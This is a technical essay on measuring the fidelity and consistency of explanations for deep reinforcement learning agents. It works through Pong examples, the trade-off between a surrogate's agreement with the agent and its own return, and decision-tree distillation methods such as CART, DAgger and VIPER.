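# Measuring the fidelity and consistency of explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

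## The agents, the kinds of explanation and the standards they are judged by

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Such a network can play a game well even when nobody, including its builders, can say why it made a particular move. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) list games, robotics, communication networks and finance among the uses of deep reinforcement learning, and name healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where this opacity hinders its use.

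Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the attempt to give reasons for an agent's actions. Its methods work in very different ways, and a wrong explanation may look as good as a right one, so explanations need to be tested.

### Learning to play Pong

The Atari game Pong, a crude version of table tennis, is simple enough to illustrate every part of the setup. In the standard research version, which the Farama Foundation maintains, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one (Farama, *Pong*). The agent receives a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, and play stops when one side reaches 21 points (*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

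The agent's state is what it observes at one step. The raw picture is a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first deep network to learn such games directly from the screen. They converted each frame to greyscale, reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames into one state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains the stacking with the example of Pong, where a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

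In each state the agent picks one of six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, or left with fire. Right and left are joystick directions that move the paddle up and down on the screen. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action.

Training aims at the return, the total reward over an episode, which here means one game. Most agents discount it, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1:

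Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives figures for a Pong agent that acts 15 times a second with γ = 0.997. A point scored 25 seconds from now counts for about 0.32, and one scored a minute from now for about 0.07.

Work on explanation often uses two more quantities. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value, V(s), is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the ball is heading for the upper right corner and a half-trained policy moves up half the time and down half the time. If moving up has a Q-value of 0.6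 and moving down has a Q-value of −0.2, the state value is 0.2 and moving up has an advantage of 0.4.

The network of Mnih and colleagues, known as a deep Q-network or DQN, produces one Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a Q-value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. Just after a strong shot, for example, all six Q-values may be high and nearly equal. An explanation method that looks for what makes the chosen Q-value high will then find the features that make the position good, which may have no bearing on why the agent moved the paddle up.

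### Why the network is hard to read

The 2013 network is small by later standards, but it is already too complex to understand by reading its weights. Its input is 28,224 numbers. The first layer slides 16 small filters over them, the second slides 32 filters over the result, the third has 256 units that each connect to everything in the layer before, and the last gives the Q-values. For six actions, that comes to roughly 680,000 weights, nearly all in the 256-unit layer. Anyone with the file can print the weights, but no single weight represents the speed of the ball or the height of the paddle, and training does not reward the network for having one that does. Agents of this family are still common test subjects. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents with a newer image-processing front end for their study of Ms. Pacman, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using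 Goal Identification*.

Delayed rewards create a difficulty in explaining agents that does not arise with image classifiers. The evidence for labelling a photograph as a cat is in the photograph, but an agent may move because of a reward that arrives much later, after thousands of steps in some games. Huber and colleagues note that the current state need not show any sign of that reward. For example, a Pong agent that drifts back to the middle after a shot is preparing for a ball that the opponent has not yet hit.

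### What each kind of explanation gives the user

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and twelve earlier surveys and found no common taxonomy of explanation methods. He proposed sorting them by two questions: what the method explains (the whole policy, one sequence of play or one action) and how it does so. Cheng and colleagues instead sort explanations by whether they point to features of the state, states within an episode, training data or the model itself. For evaluators, it is more useful to sort methods by what they give the user, because that determines which tests apply.

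A saliency map is a picture laid over the game frame that marks the parts that mattered most for a decision, according to the method. Where the state is a list of quantities, such as ball height and ball speed, an attribution gives each quantity a number for how much it mattered. Huber and colleagues distinguish three ways of making saliency maps. The first computes the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. The second passes relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer, under special rules. The third covers or blurs parts of the frame and measures how much the output changes. It works on any agent because it needs only inputs and outputs. In Pong, a saliency map might show a bright patch on the ball, but the patch does not show whether the ball's position or its direction mattered, or what the agent would do if the ball were elsewhere.

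A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the agent, and it gives the user an explanation for every state instead of for one frame. Very often it is a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions (is the ball above the middle of the paddle? is it moving right?) that ends in an action. Among the works that Saulières classifies as surrogate models of a policy, 17 of 34 use decision trees, 9 use graphs, 5 use programs, and the rest use rules or equations. A tree that tested individual pixels would be little easier to read than the network, so somebody usually has to supply named quantities first, such as the ball's position.

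Other methods identify critical moments, the steps at which the agent's choice affected the outcome. StateMask, a 2023 method that Cheng and colleagues describe, trains a second network in parallel with the agent's own. The second network learns at which steps the agent can act at random without much effect on the final reward, and the remaining steps are critical. In Pong, these would probably be the steps just before the ball reaches the paddle. The user must still work out why those steps matter. Some methods instead estimate importance from recorded games. Cheng and colleagues warn that the fidelity of these methods depends heavily on the recordings and that the methods have trouble with states the recordings lack.

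Text explanations vary in how much they try to explain. One method in the Ms. Pacman study states the agent's next action in a sentence. Another uses words and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps. Cheng and colleagues want more text explanations, including full narratives of an agent's goals and strategy. They argue that non-experts struggle to work out a strategy from highlighted pixels and frames. However, it is easy to write a fluent description of a strategy that the agent does not have.

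The remaining option is to replace the opaque network with a policy that people can read. Saulières counts 54 works that do this. In 20 of them the policy is a hierarchy, with one level choosing subtasks and another carrying them out. The others use rules (12), decision trees (10), graphs, equations or short programs. A readable Pong policy might be the single line "if the ball is above the paddle, go up; otherwise go down".

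### Post-hoc and intrinsic explanations

Saliency maps, surrogates, selections of critical moments and most textual explanations are post-hoc explanations, produced after training for an agent that remains unreadable. A policy that is readable by design is an intrinsic explanation. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the agent, the two can disagree, and an evaluator has to find out how far they do. An intrinsic explanation cannot disagree with the policy because it is the policy, but the evaluator still has to test whether it plays well and whether a person can follow it.

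A decision tree can be either a post-hoc explanation or the agent itself. A tree that imitates the network is a post-hoc explanation as long as the network controls the paddle. Once the tree takes control, it becomes the agent, and its resemblance to the old network no longer matters. Surveys group these cases differently. Cheng and colleagues put both transparent policies and rules extracted from opaque ones in their model-level group, while Saulières counts the two separately. It is therefore safest to check in each paper which model chooses the actions.

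### Four criteria from 1995

The standards for judging a surrogate are older than deep reinforcement learning. In the late 1980s researchers began turning trained neural networks into if-then rules, which is known as rule extraction. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, set four criteria for the extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported the same year that their extracted decision trees had high fidelity and were accurate and comprehensible. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still called the four criteria the prevailing framework and gave the usual way of measuring each.

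Fidelity is the share of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer. If a tree and the Pong network choose the same action in 930 of 1,000 recorded states, the tree's fidelity is 93 per cent.

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of test examples that the rules get right. This definition does not transfer directly to agents because, as Bewley (2020) points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, no answer key lists the correct action for each state. The closest equivalent is the return that the extracted model earns when it acts for itself. A tree that takes over the paddle and beats the computer 21–12 does well on this criterion, however often its actions differ from the network's. Zhou showed that pursuing either accuracy or agreement with the network can reduce the other.

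Extracted rules are consistent if those from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. For example, two trees fitted to the same Pong agent from separate batches of games should choose the same paddle movement in the same states. Bewley defines consistency more broadly, as stability under reasonable variations in the training conditions. The older definition concerns only outputs, so two trees that choose the same actions would pass even if they tested quite different conditions and gave a user two different explanations.

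Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules in an explanation and the conditions in each rule. For trees, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) uses the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. By this measure, a tree for Pong that needs four questions in every state is more comprehensible than one that needs forty. The count is only a proxy, because it does not show whether anybody understood the tree.

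*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a later review, adds completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. An ordinary decision tree is always complete because every state reaches a leaf.

These definitions fit rules and trees. A saliency map does not predict an action that can be compared with the agent's choice, so researchers have had to define fidelity differently for it. According to Cheng and colleagues, evaluators commonly remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall means higher fidelity. Both measurements are called fidelity, but they are on different scales, so a tree's 93 per cent and a saliency map's fall of six points cannot be used to rank the two methods.

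### User studies and fidelity

In 2021, Huber and colleagues wrote that explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents had so far mostly been evaluated in user studies. Such studies are necessary, since only readers can show that an explanation is readable, but they cannot establish fidelity on their own. Participants see a frame, an action and an explanation, but not the computation that produced the action, so they can only compare the explanation with what a sensible player would attend to. For example, viewers will probably approve of a saliency map that always highlights the ball and the agent's own paddle, even if the network actually relies on the opponent's paddle. Huber and colleagues warned that user studies alone might measure only how convincing the maps look.

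There is evidence that even uninformative explanations can win users' approval. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with move recommendations from a computer and then solve test puzzles. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got an empty justification, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers report that their results support the claim that most explanations raise satisfaction, regardless of quality or correctness. They also cite a small earlier study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones. The chess work is still in progress, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so it does not test any XRL method. It does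 count against the very common study design that compares an explanation with no explanation.

A stricter design gives participants a task with a right answer. Towers and colleagues trained separate Ms. Pacman agents for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time with a video of the agent's behaviour from a similar moment in its training, 34.9 per cent with the description of expected rewards, 28.7 per cent with the sentence naming the next action, and 22.5 per cent with a saliency method called SARFA. Guessing would give 25 per cent. One goal contributed most to the 34.9 per cent, since only the agent trained to lose a life expected negative rewards and participants could recognise it by the minus sign.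 How well participants thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. This supports the caution in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that self-reports may capture only which explanation people prefer, and not whether they can act on it.

Even so, a score on such a task does not measure fidelity. SARFA may have failed for at least two reasons. Its maps may show incorrectly what the network relies on, or they may show it correctly while people, who would rely on other things, draw the wrong conclusion. Towers and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, but the survey answers cannot distinguish it from the first. The highest-scoring videos show how the agent behaves, but not how the network chooses its actions.

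Replacing the participants with a calculation does not help either if human judgement is still the standard. Huber and colleagues report that in 2020 Puri and colleagues scored saliency maps for a chess agent against the pieces that human experts had marked as important. A high score shows that the map agrees with the experts, but checking whether it agrees with the agent requires altering the position and running the network again.

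## Deciding whether to measure agreement with the agent or success at the task

An evaluator who has extracted a decision tree from a Pong agent can count how often the tree chooses the agent's action, or let the tree play and record its return. The two scores can rank the same trees in opposite orders. Zhou explained in 2004 why they conflict for classifiers, and Bewley argued in 2020 that the conflict is worse for agents.

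### Zhou's dilemma

Take a test set X. Write h(x) for the correct answer to example x, f_N(x) for the network's answer and f_R(x) for the answer that the extracted rules give. In these symbols, Zhou's definitions of the two criteria are

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

If someone adds one example to X that the network gets wrong and revises the rules to cover it, the rules will lose accuracy by copying the network's answer or lose fidelity by giving the correct one. Rules therefore cannot score 100 per cent on both measures if the network makes any mistakes on X. Rules with 100 per cent fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, even if an earlier version was more accurate.

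Zhou had encountered this problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. It produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and the reverse under another. The four criteria from 1995 gave no reason to prefer either configuration.

Two guarantees limit the conflict between fidelity and accuracy for classifiers, but neither holds for agents. First, rules that match a network on 98 per cent of examples are at most two percentage points more or less accurate than it, because two models can differ in accuracy only on examples where they give different answers. Second, if the network makes no errors, the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy.

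Zhou chooses between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. Some people want an accurate model that they can read, and use the network only as a means of getting one. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks, regards it as the main goal of the field, and would drop fidelity from its criteria. Others want to understand a network that will stay in use. Zhou calls this rule extraction *for* neural networks and would drop accuracy from its criteria. Rules that outperform the network are then undesirable, because they do not show how the network works. For example, if a Pong agent always misses balls in the bottom corner, a tree that catches them plays better than the agent but explains it poorly, because the tree does not reveal this weakness.

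### Six measures for agents

An agent's actions affect which states it meets next, and so do a surrogate's. If a tree moves the paddle slightly late, the next frame may be one that the agent would never have produced, and the tree has to act there too. Small differences can build up until the two policies are playing in different parts of the state space, which researchers call covariate shift. An agreement rate therefore means little until the evaluator says which states it covers. In general form,

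fidelity over d = Prob{the surrogate's action in s = the agent's action in s}, for states s drawn from a distribution d.

Bewley distinguishes three choices of d.

**The agent's states.** The evaluator takes states from the agent's own games, so the score measures how well the surrogate describes what the agent normally does. Bewley considers this the obvious default for anyone who wants to understand the agent. Recorded games are enough to calculate the score.

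The evaluator can measure agreement in the states that the surrogate's own actions lead to, by letting the surrogate play and checking what the agent would have done in each state. Recordings of the agent are not enough for this, because the agent may never have visited some of these states and has to be run in them.

The evaluator can test an explanation on selected states that strongly affect the return or bear on a particular question, such as how the agent deals with fast balls. The result holds only for those states, so readers need to know how the evaluator chose them.

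Bewley's other measures do not count matching actions in a fixed set of states.

The surrogate's return takes the place of accuracy and shows whether the surrogate can perform the task. Researchers estimate it by running the surrogate for many episodes and averaging the returns. A high return is not evidence that the surrogate resembles the agent, because a surrogate that performs well must differ from an agent that performs badly.

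The absolute difference between the surrogate's return and the agent's shows whether swapping one for the other would change the score, but two policies can reach the same score by very different play. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) compared a new method on Pong with VIPER, the tree-extraction method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). The trees performed comparably, but the measured discrepancy in state distribution was 0.0871 for the new method and 0.3445 for VIPER.

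A policy's **state-action occupancy** is how often it is in each state and takes each action there. Comparing the surrogate's occupancy with the agent's shows whether they behave alike over whole games, both in where they go and in what they do. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Bewley notes that if the occupancies match perfectly, the two policies are identical and so the surrogate scores perfectly on every other measure. Strictly, this holds only for states that the policies reach. A readable surrogate will rarely match perfectly, and when it doesn't, a smaller difference in occupancy does not necessarily mean better agreement or a higher return.

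### A policy that nearly always agrees and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which the measures give different results. It has a row of positions with the start, s₀, in the middle, k positions on each side, and a time limit of T = 3(k + 1) steps. With k = 9, the row runs from s₋₉ to s₉ and the limit is 30 steps. Moving down from s₋₈, one position short of the left end, leads to a reward of T, or 30. Reaching the right end, s₉, gives a reward of T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1; with α = 0.5, the reward is 29.5. There are no other rewards, and a player who walks off either end is out of the game.

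The agent plays perfectly. It walks left for eight steps, goes down at s₋₈ and collects 30. Suppose only two surrogates are simple enough to consider, "always go left" and "always go right". The surrogate that always goes left copies the agent's eight steps, but then passes the exit, walks off the end and earns nothing. The one that always goes right walks to s₉ and earns 29.5.

Each surrogate makes ten decisions. "Always left" differs from the agent only at s₋₈. "Always right" agrees with it only at s₉, where right is the only available move. Working out all six measures gives the following:

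| Measure | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the agent's states | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Agreement on the surrogate's own states | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Agreement at s₋₈ alone | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Return (the agent earns 30) | 0 | 29.5 |
| Gap in return | 30 | 0.5 |
| Difference in occupancy (Jensen–Shannon, in bits, over the decisions counted above; 1 means no overlap) | 0.16 | 1 |

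The proof in the paper's appendix gives different disagreement rates on the surrogates' own states: 1/T for "always left" and 1 − 1/T for "always right", which would be 1/30 and 29/30 here. No single way of counting produces both. As shares of the decisions made, the rates are 1/10 and 9/10. Each surrogate spends 20 of the 30 steps in an end state with nothing to decide, so as shares of all 30 steps, the rates are 1/30 and 9/30. The slip does not affect the theorem, which concerns only how the rates change as T grows. On either count, only the disagreement of "always left" shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer.

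The two surrogates differ in how much return their disagreements with the agent lose. Bastani and colleagues define the loss of an action as V(s) − Q(s, a), the negative of its advantage, using the agent's values. They prove that the sum of the expected losses over a surrogate's episode equals the return it loses relative to the agent. The one disagreement of "always left" loses 30. The first eight disagreements of "always right" lose nothing, since a player who has gone the wrong way can still turn round and reach the prize in time. The ninth, the step into s₉, loses 0.5. VIPER uses losses of this kind to determine which states matter most when it trains a tree.

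Zhou's dilemma arises only when the network makes mistakes, because the two scores coincide for a perfect classifier. With a perfect agent, like the one here, they can still be at opposite extremes, because an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally even though some affect success at the task more than others. Since the problem is artificial, it proves only that such a reversal can happen, not how often it does. Neither explanation of the agent is good, since "always right" mispredicts almost every move and "always left" omits the reason for going left.

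### Bewley's cases

Bewley argued that several published studies had trained a surrogate for one of these measures and then judged it by another.

One of them concerns the Mario AI benchmark, a research version of the platform game. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled an agent into a soft decision tree, in which each branching node applies a learned filter to the input. To interpret the agent, they inspected the filters to see which features led to which actions. They also let trees of different sizes play the game. According to Bewley, the average reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the agent's, and increasing the depth from six to seven doubled the tree's size without improving the reward. He takes this as a clear illustration of the difference between optimising for fidelity and optimising for return. His figures would show this difference if agreement had kept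 rising while the reward stayed level, but he reports no agreement rates, and the larger tree may have been no better on either measure.

The other case is Bewley's own earlier work. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees to the drivers in a traffic simulator, where 11 vehicles share a track and choose among five levels of acceleration. They grew a very large tree and pruned it back in stages, measuring how often each version predicted the driver's action and how often the simulated traffic failed when that version did the driving. Bewley later reported that the largest trees agreed with the driver more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

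The original results are less dramatic. The drivers were two hand-written controllers, not trained agents. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, which a surrogate could in principle copy exactly. The other could not be written as a finite tree, and agreement with it stopped at about 97.5 per cent, so the 99.9 per cent figure must come from the first. Failures included traffic stalls as well as collisions. Most importantly, failures were rare. Over a wide range of tree sizes, Bewley and colleagues counted an average of one or two per 100 episodes for the first controller and three or four for the second, so a twofold difference could easily be chance. They did suggest a possible mechanism, that a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly. But they also found that trees that agreed more with the controller generally failed less. Trees without information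 about junctions did badly on both measures.

Pong provides better evidence. The 2021 comparison described above included a version of VIPER that learned only from states in the agent's own games. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* reports that this version's fidelity was equivalent, but its return was −7.6 against 21.0, which is the difference between usually losing and winning every point. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found that a tree playing the spacecraft game LunarLander agreed with the agent more often than a logistic regression did, but earned less than a quarter as much reward.

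Bewley also objects to VIPER itself, writing that Bastani and colleagues trained a tree on the states that the tree visits, and then analysed it to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. This is not quite accurate, because they wanted controllers whose safety they could verify, and they proved properties of the trees. Still, their results support his worry about inferring the agent's properties from the tree's. In a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree with 31 nodes scored perfectly in test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The neural network did not have this fault, so anyone who read the tree as a description of the network would have been misled, and the tree's perfect score would not have revealed the error.

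A subtler version of the mistake is to run two policies separately and compare their actions moment by moment. Bewley criticises a 2019 car-following study by Nageshrao and colleagues for this. After a few seconds the two cars are in different situations, so they may act differently at the same moment even if the two policies would choose the same action in the same state.

### Whether the two aims can mix

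Zhou and Bewley draw the same conclusion, that people should optimise for success at the task if they plan to replace the agent and for fidelity if they plan to keep it, and that no position in between is coherent.

The objection to blended scores is right. In the problem with the row of positions, "always left" agrees with the agent on 90 per cent of its own decisions and earns none of the return, while "always right" agrees on 10 per cent and earns 98 per cent of the return. Their averages are 45 and 54 per cent, and neither would help someone who wants to understand the agent or someone who wants to replace it.

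A study can also report reward and fidelity separately. *MoËT* (2019), which introduced a surrogate made of several trees, plots every model by both scores and compares the models that no other model beats on both. On Pong, its two variants and VIPER all reached the maximum reward of 21, but the two variants had higher fidelity than VIPER. Someone who wants a readable Pong player can therefore choose one that plays more like the original agent without giving up any reward.

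Some people need both agreement with the agent and success at the task. An operator who has run a controller for years and trained staff around its habits may want a readable replacement that performs equally well and behaves the same way, so that nobody is surprised. This purpose fits neither side of Zhou's division. Of Bewley's measures, the difference in occupancy suits it best.

A more serious challenge comes from researchers who share Bewley's aim of understanding the agent but still require the surrogate to be able to play. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, also used Mario, but with if-then rules instead of a soft tree. They recorded 50 episodes of a trained agent and fitted rules to its choices. The rules could choose any action whose probability was at least 90 per cent of the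 best action's. Most of the ten resulting rules made Mario jump. Jumping was most often the agent's best action, so the rules were a reasonable summary when judged by agreement. But Mario has to move right to finish the level, and the rules did not get him to the end.

The researchers concluded that such rules risk explaining a "degenerate policy" instead of the one the agent had learned. They illustrate this with a simpler case, a 20 by 20 grid where an agent walks to the top right corner. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a muddy cell near the middle. Two rules summarise its behaviour almost everywhere: go right until the last column, then go up. But these rules lead straight through the mud, so a reader would not learn that the agent avoids it.

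To fix this, they ran the agent again, collected the states where the rules gave a different action from the agent's, and learned more detailed rules from the agent's choices there. On the grid, this produced seven rules that give a route around the mud. In Mario, following the refined rules earned about as much as the agent did over 50 episodes. They kept the original ten rules as a summary, with the refinements beneath them.

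Bewley compares deploying a surrogate built for understanding to fielding sports analytics software in a football match. His framework can address the missing mud by measuring agreement on selected states, but someone has to know which states to select. The choice is obvious in a grid. In Mario, Coppens and colleagues could tell that something important was missing because the rules failed to finish the level. They then repaired the rules using only agreement with the agent, so their work supports using return to detect problems more than using it as the goal.

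A surrogate can earn a high return without being faithful, as "always right" demonstrates. A low return does show that the surrogate differs from the agent, since one that made the agent's choice in every state the agent visits would earn the same return. However, the mistakes that lower the return may occur in states the agent never visits. A tree might make one harmless choice that the agent would not, reach positions that the agent never gets into, and lose the game there. It would earn a low return and still be a good description of how the agent plays.

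An evaluator can tell these cases apart by running the agent on each state in the surrogate's losing games and using the agent's Q-values to find the disagreements that reduce expected return the most. If the agent reaches similar states in its own games, the surrogate gets an important decision wrong, and its high agreement rate is misleading. If the agent never reaches such states, the low return is a reason not to deploy the surrogate, but not a reason to distrust it as a description of the agent's usual play.

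## Distilling an agent into a decision tree

The first step in making a surrogate tree is to choose its features, the named quantities it can test. The next steps are to collect states, label each one with the action the agent chooses there, fit a tree to the labels, and limit the tree's size so that a person can read it. Each step affects how well the tree agrees with the agent and how well it plays.

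The agent and the tree can take different inputs. In the 2018 Pong experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the agent received the screen image, while the tree received a short list of positions and speeds extracted from that image. If the list omits information that the agent's choices depend on, no fitting method can recover it.

### How CART chooses a question

Most distillation studies fit their trees with CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the labelled states in one group. It tries splitting the group on every feature at every threshold, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and repeats the search inside each of the two resulting groups.

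The usual measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of the group's states that carry action k. Suppose there are ten recorded Pong states, and the agent moves up in five and down in five. Their impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Three possible questions divide them as follows:

| Question | Yes | No | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
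| Is the ball moving right? | 2 up, 2 down | 3 up, 3 down | 0.50 |
| Is the ball in the upper half of the screen? | 4 up, 1 down | 1 up, 4 down | 0.32 |
| Is the ball above the paddle? | 5 up, 1 down | 0 up, 4 down | 0.17 |

For the last question, the six "yes" states have an impurity of 1 − (5/6)² − (1/6)² = 0.28 and the four "no" states have an impurity of 0. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.17. CART therefore picks this question, turns the four "no" states into a leaf labelled "down", and then searches for a question that divides the other six.

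This example works only if someone has supplied the height difference between ball and paddle as a feature. Ordinary CART compares one feature at a time with a fixed number. If it has only the two heights, it must approximate "ball above paddle" with a staircase of thresholds, which makes the tree much larger.

CART also gives every state equal weight, so a state in which the wrong action loses the point affects the impurity as much as a state in which the action makes no difference.

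### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The easiest way to collect states is to record the agent's own games. Behaviour cloning fits a model, here a decision tree, to these recordings alone. It treats imitation as ordinary classification, which assumes that the model will be used on the same kinds of states it was trained on. Once the tree chooses the actions, the states it reaches can differ from the recorded ones. This covariate shift breaks the assumption, and the tree is likely to make more mistakes in states that the recordings lack.

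In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* restates. Suppose a game lasts T steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the clone chooses wrongly in a share ε of the agent's states. Writing J for the total expected cost,

J(clone) ≤ J(agent) + T²ε.

T appears squared because the clone has T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. In a game of 1,000 steps, a tree that agrees with the agent 99.9 per cent of the time has T²ε = 1,000, so the bound allows it to lose all the reward. Many clones do far better than this worst case, but a high agreement rate on recordings cannot rule it out.

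A skilled agent's recorded episodes can make especially poor training data. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, investigated why some of their earlier trees had failed. An agent that swings up a pendulum spends most of each episode holding it upright, so thousands of nearly identical states outweigh the few that show the swing. The agent also avoids bad positions, so the recordings do not show what it would do in them.

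DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, fills these gaps by also collecting data while the tree plays. The first tree learns from the agent's games. That tree then plays, and the agent labels every state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. These states are added to the earlier ones, a new tree is trained on all of them, and the cycle repeats. If a tree tends to move the paddle too late, the next tree's training data will include states where the paddle is late, labelled with the actions the agent would take to recover.

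With DAgger, the lost reward grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose, T is the length of the game, and ε is the error on states that the trees visit. If the player can recover from mistakes, u is small and the lost reward grows in proportion to T. If one mistake forfeits all later reward, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of collecting states on seven control tasks: the agent's own episodes, random points in a box around the states it visits, and an iterative method much like DAgger. The iterative method worked best. It started with 20,000 states from the agent's episodes and added 1,000 in each round from the best tree so far. Some random points are physically impossible. For example, a randomly chosen cosine and sine will usually not belong to the same angle.

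Whether to use DAgger depends on what the tree is for. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* criticizes DAgger because some of the states it adds change the tree's structure even though the agent would never encounter them. A tree meant for deployment has to handle those states. But if the tree is meant to explain the agent and is limited to 15 questions, it may waste several of them on states the agent never reaches.

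### VIPER line by line

VIPER is DAgger for decision trees, except that it samples training states with weights that favour those where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. Its inputs are the agent, the agent's Q-values, the number of rounds N and the number of games per round M.

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Play M games, using the agent in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds. Label every state with the agent's action.
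3. Add these states to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset at random, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a CART tree to the training set.
6. After N rounds of steps 2 to 5, test all N trees and return the best.

The weights come from the loss that Bastani and colleagues define for a policy π in a state s:

ℓ(s, π) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)).

V* and Q* are the agent's values.

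A short calculation shows why these losses add up to the return that the tree gives up relative to the agent. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states in a game that the tree plays, and r₀, r₁, r₂, … the rewards. By definition, Q* for the tree's action at step t is the reward rₜ plus the expected value of V* in the next state. On average, then, the loss at step t is

V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁).

When these losses are added up over the game, each V* after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the sum of the rewards, which is the agent's expected return minus the tree's. The lemma in the paper expresses this as

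T ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π*),

where ℓ(π) is the average loss per step and J is the expected return with its sign reversed.

The equation is exact even if the agent plays badly. If the tree outperforms the agent, the total loss is negative. But the equation holds only when the average is taken over the states that the tree visits, which is one reason to let the tree play in step 2.

CART cannot minimise this loss directly, because it learns from labelled examples and treats every wrong label alike. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight that depends on the worst available action:

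w(s) = V*(s) − minₐ Q*(s, a).

Suppose that when the ball is about to reach the paddle, the best action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the worst has −0.6. The state's weight is the difference, 1.4. When the ball is travelling away, the two values might be 0.50 and 0.48, which gives a weight of 0.02. The first state is then 70 times as likely to enter the training set.

Basing the weights on the worst action is a crude shortcut, and it fails on the row of positions that Bastani and colleagues constructed to justify their loss. In that problem, an unavailable move ends the game, so going down too early earns nothing. The worst action therefore reduces the total reward by 30 in every position on the agent's route, not just at the exit, so all the weights are equal and resampling has no effect. If the only candidates are "always left" and "always right", VIPER will choose "always left", which matches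 more of the labels but earns no reward. The theorem about this problem is correct, but it concerns the loss of the action the surrogate takes, not the weights VIPER uses.

The theoretical guarantee does not cover VIPER either. It applies to a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, and requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have. Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

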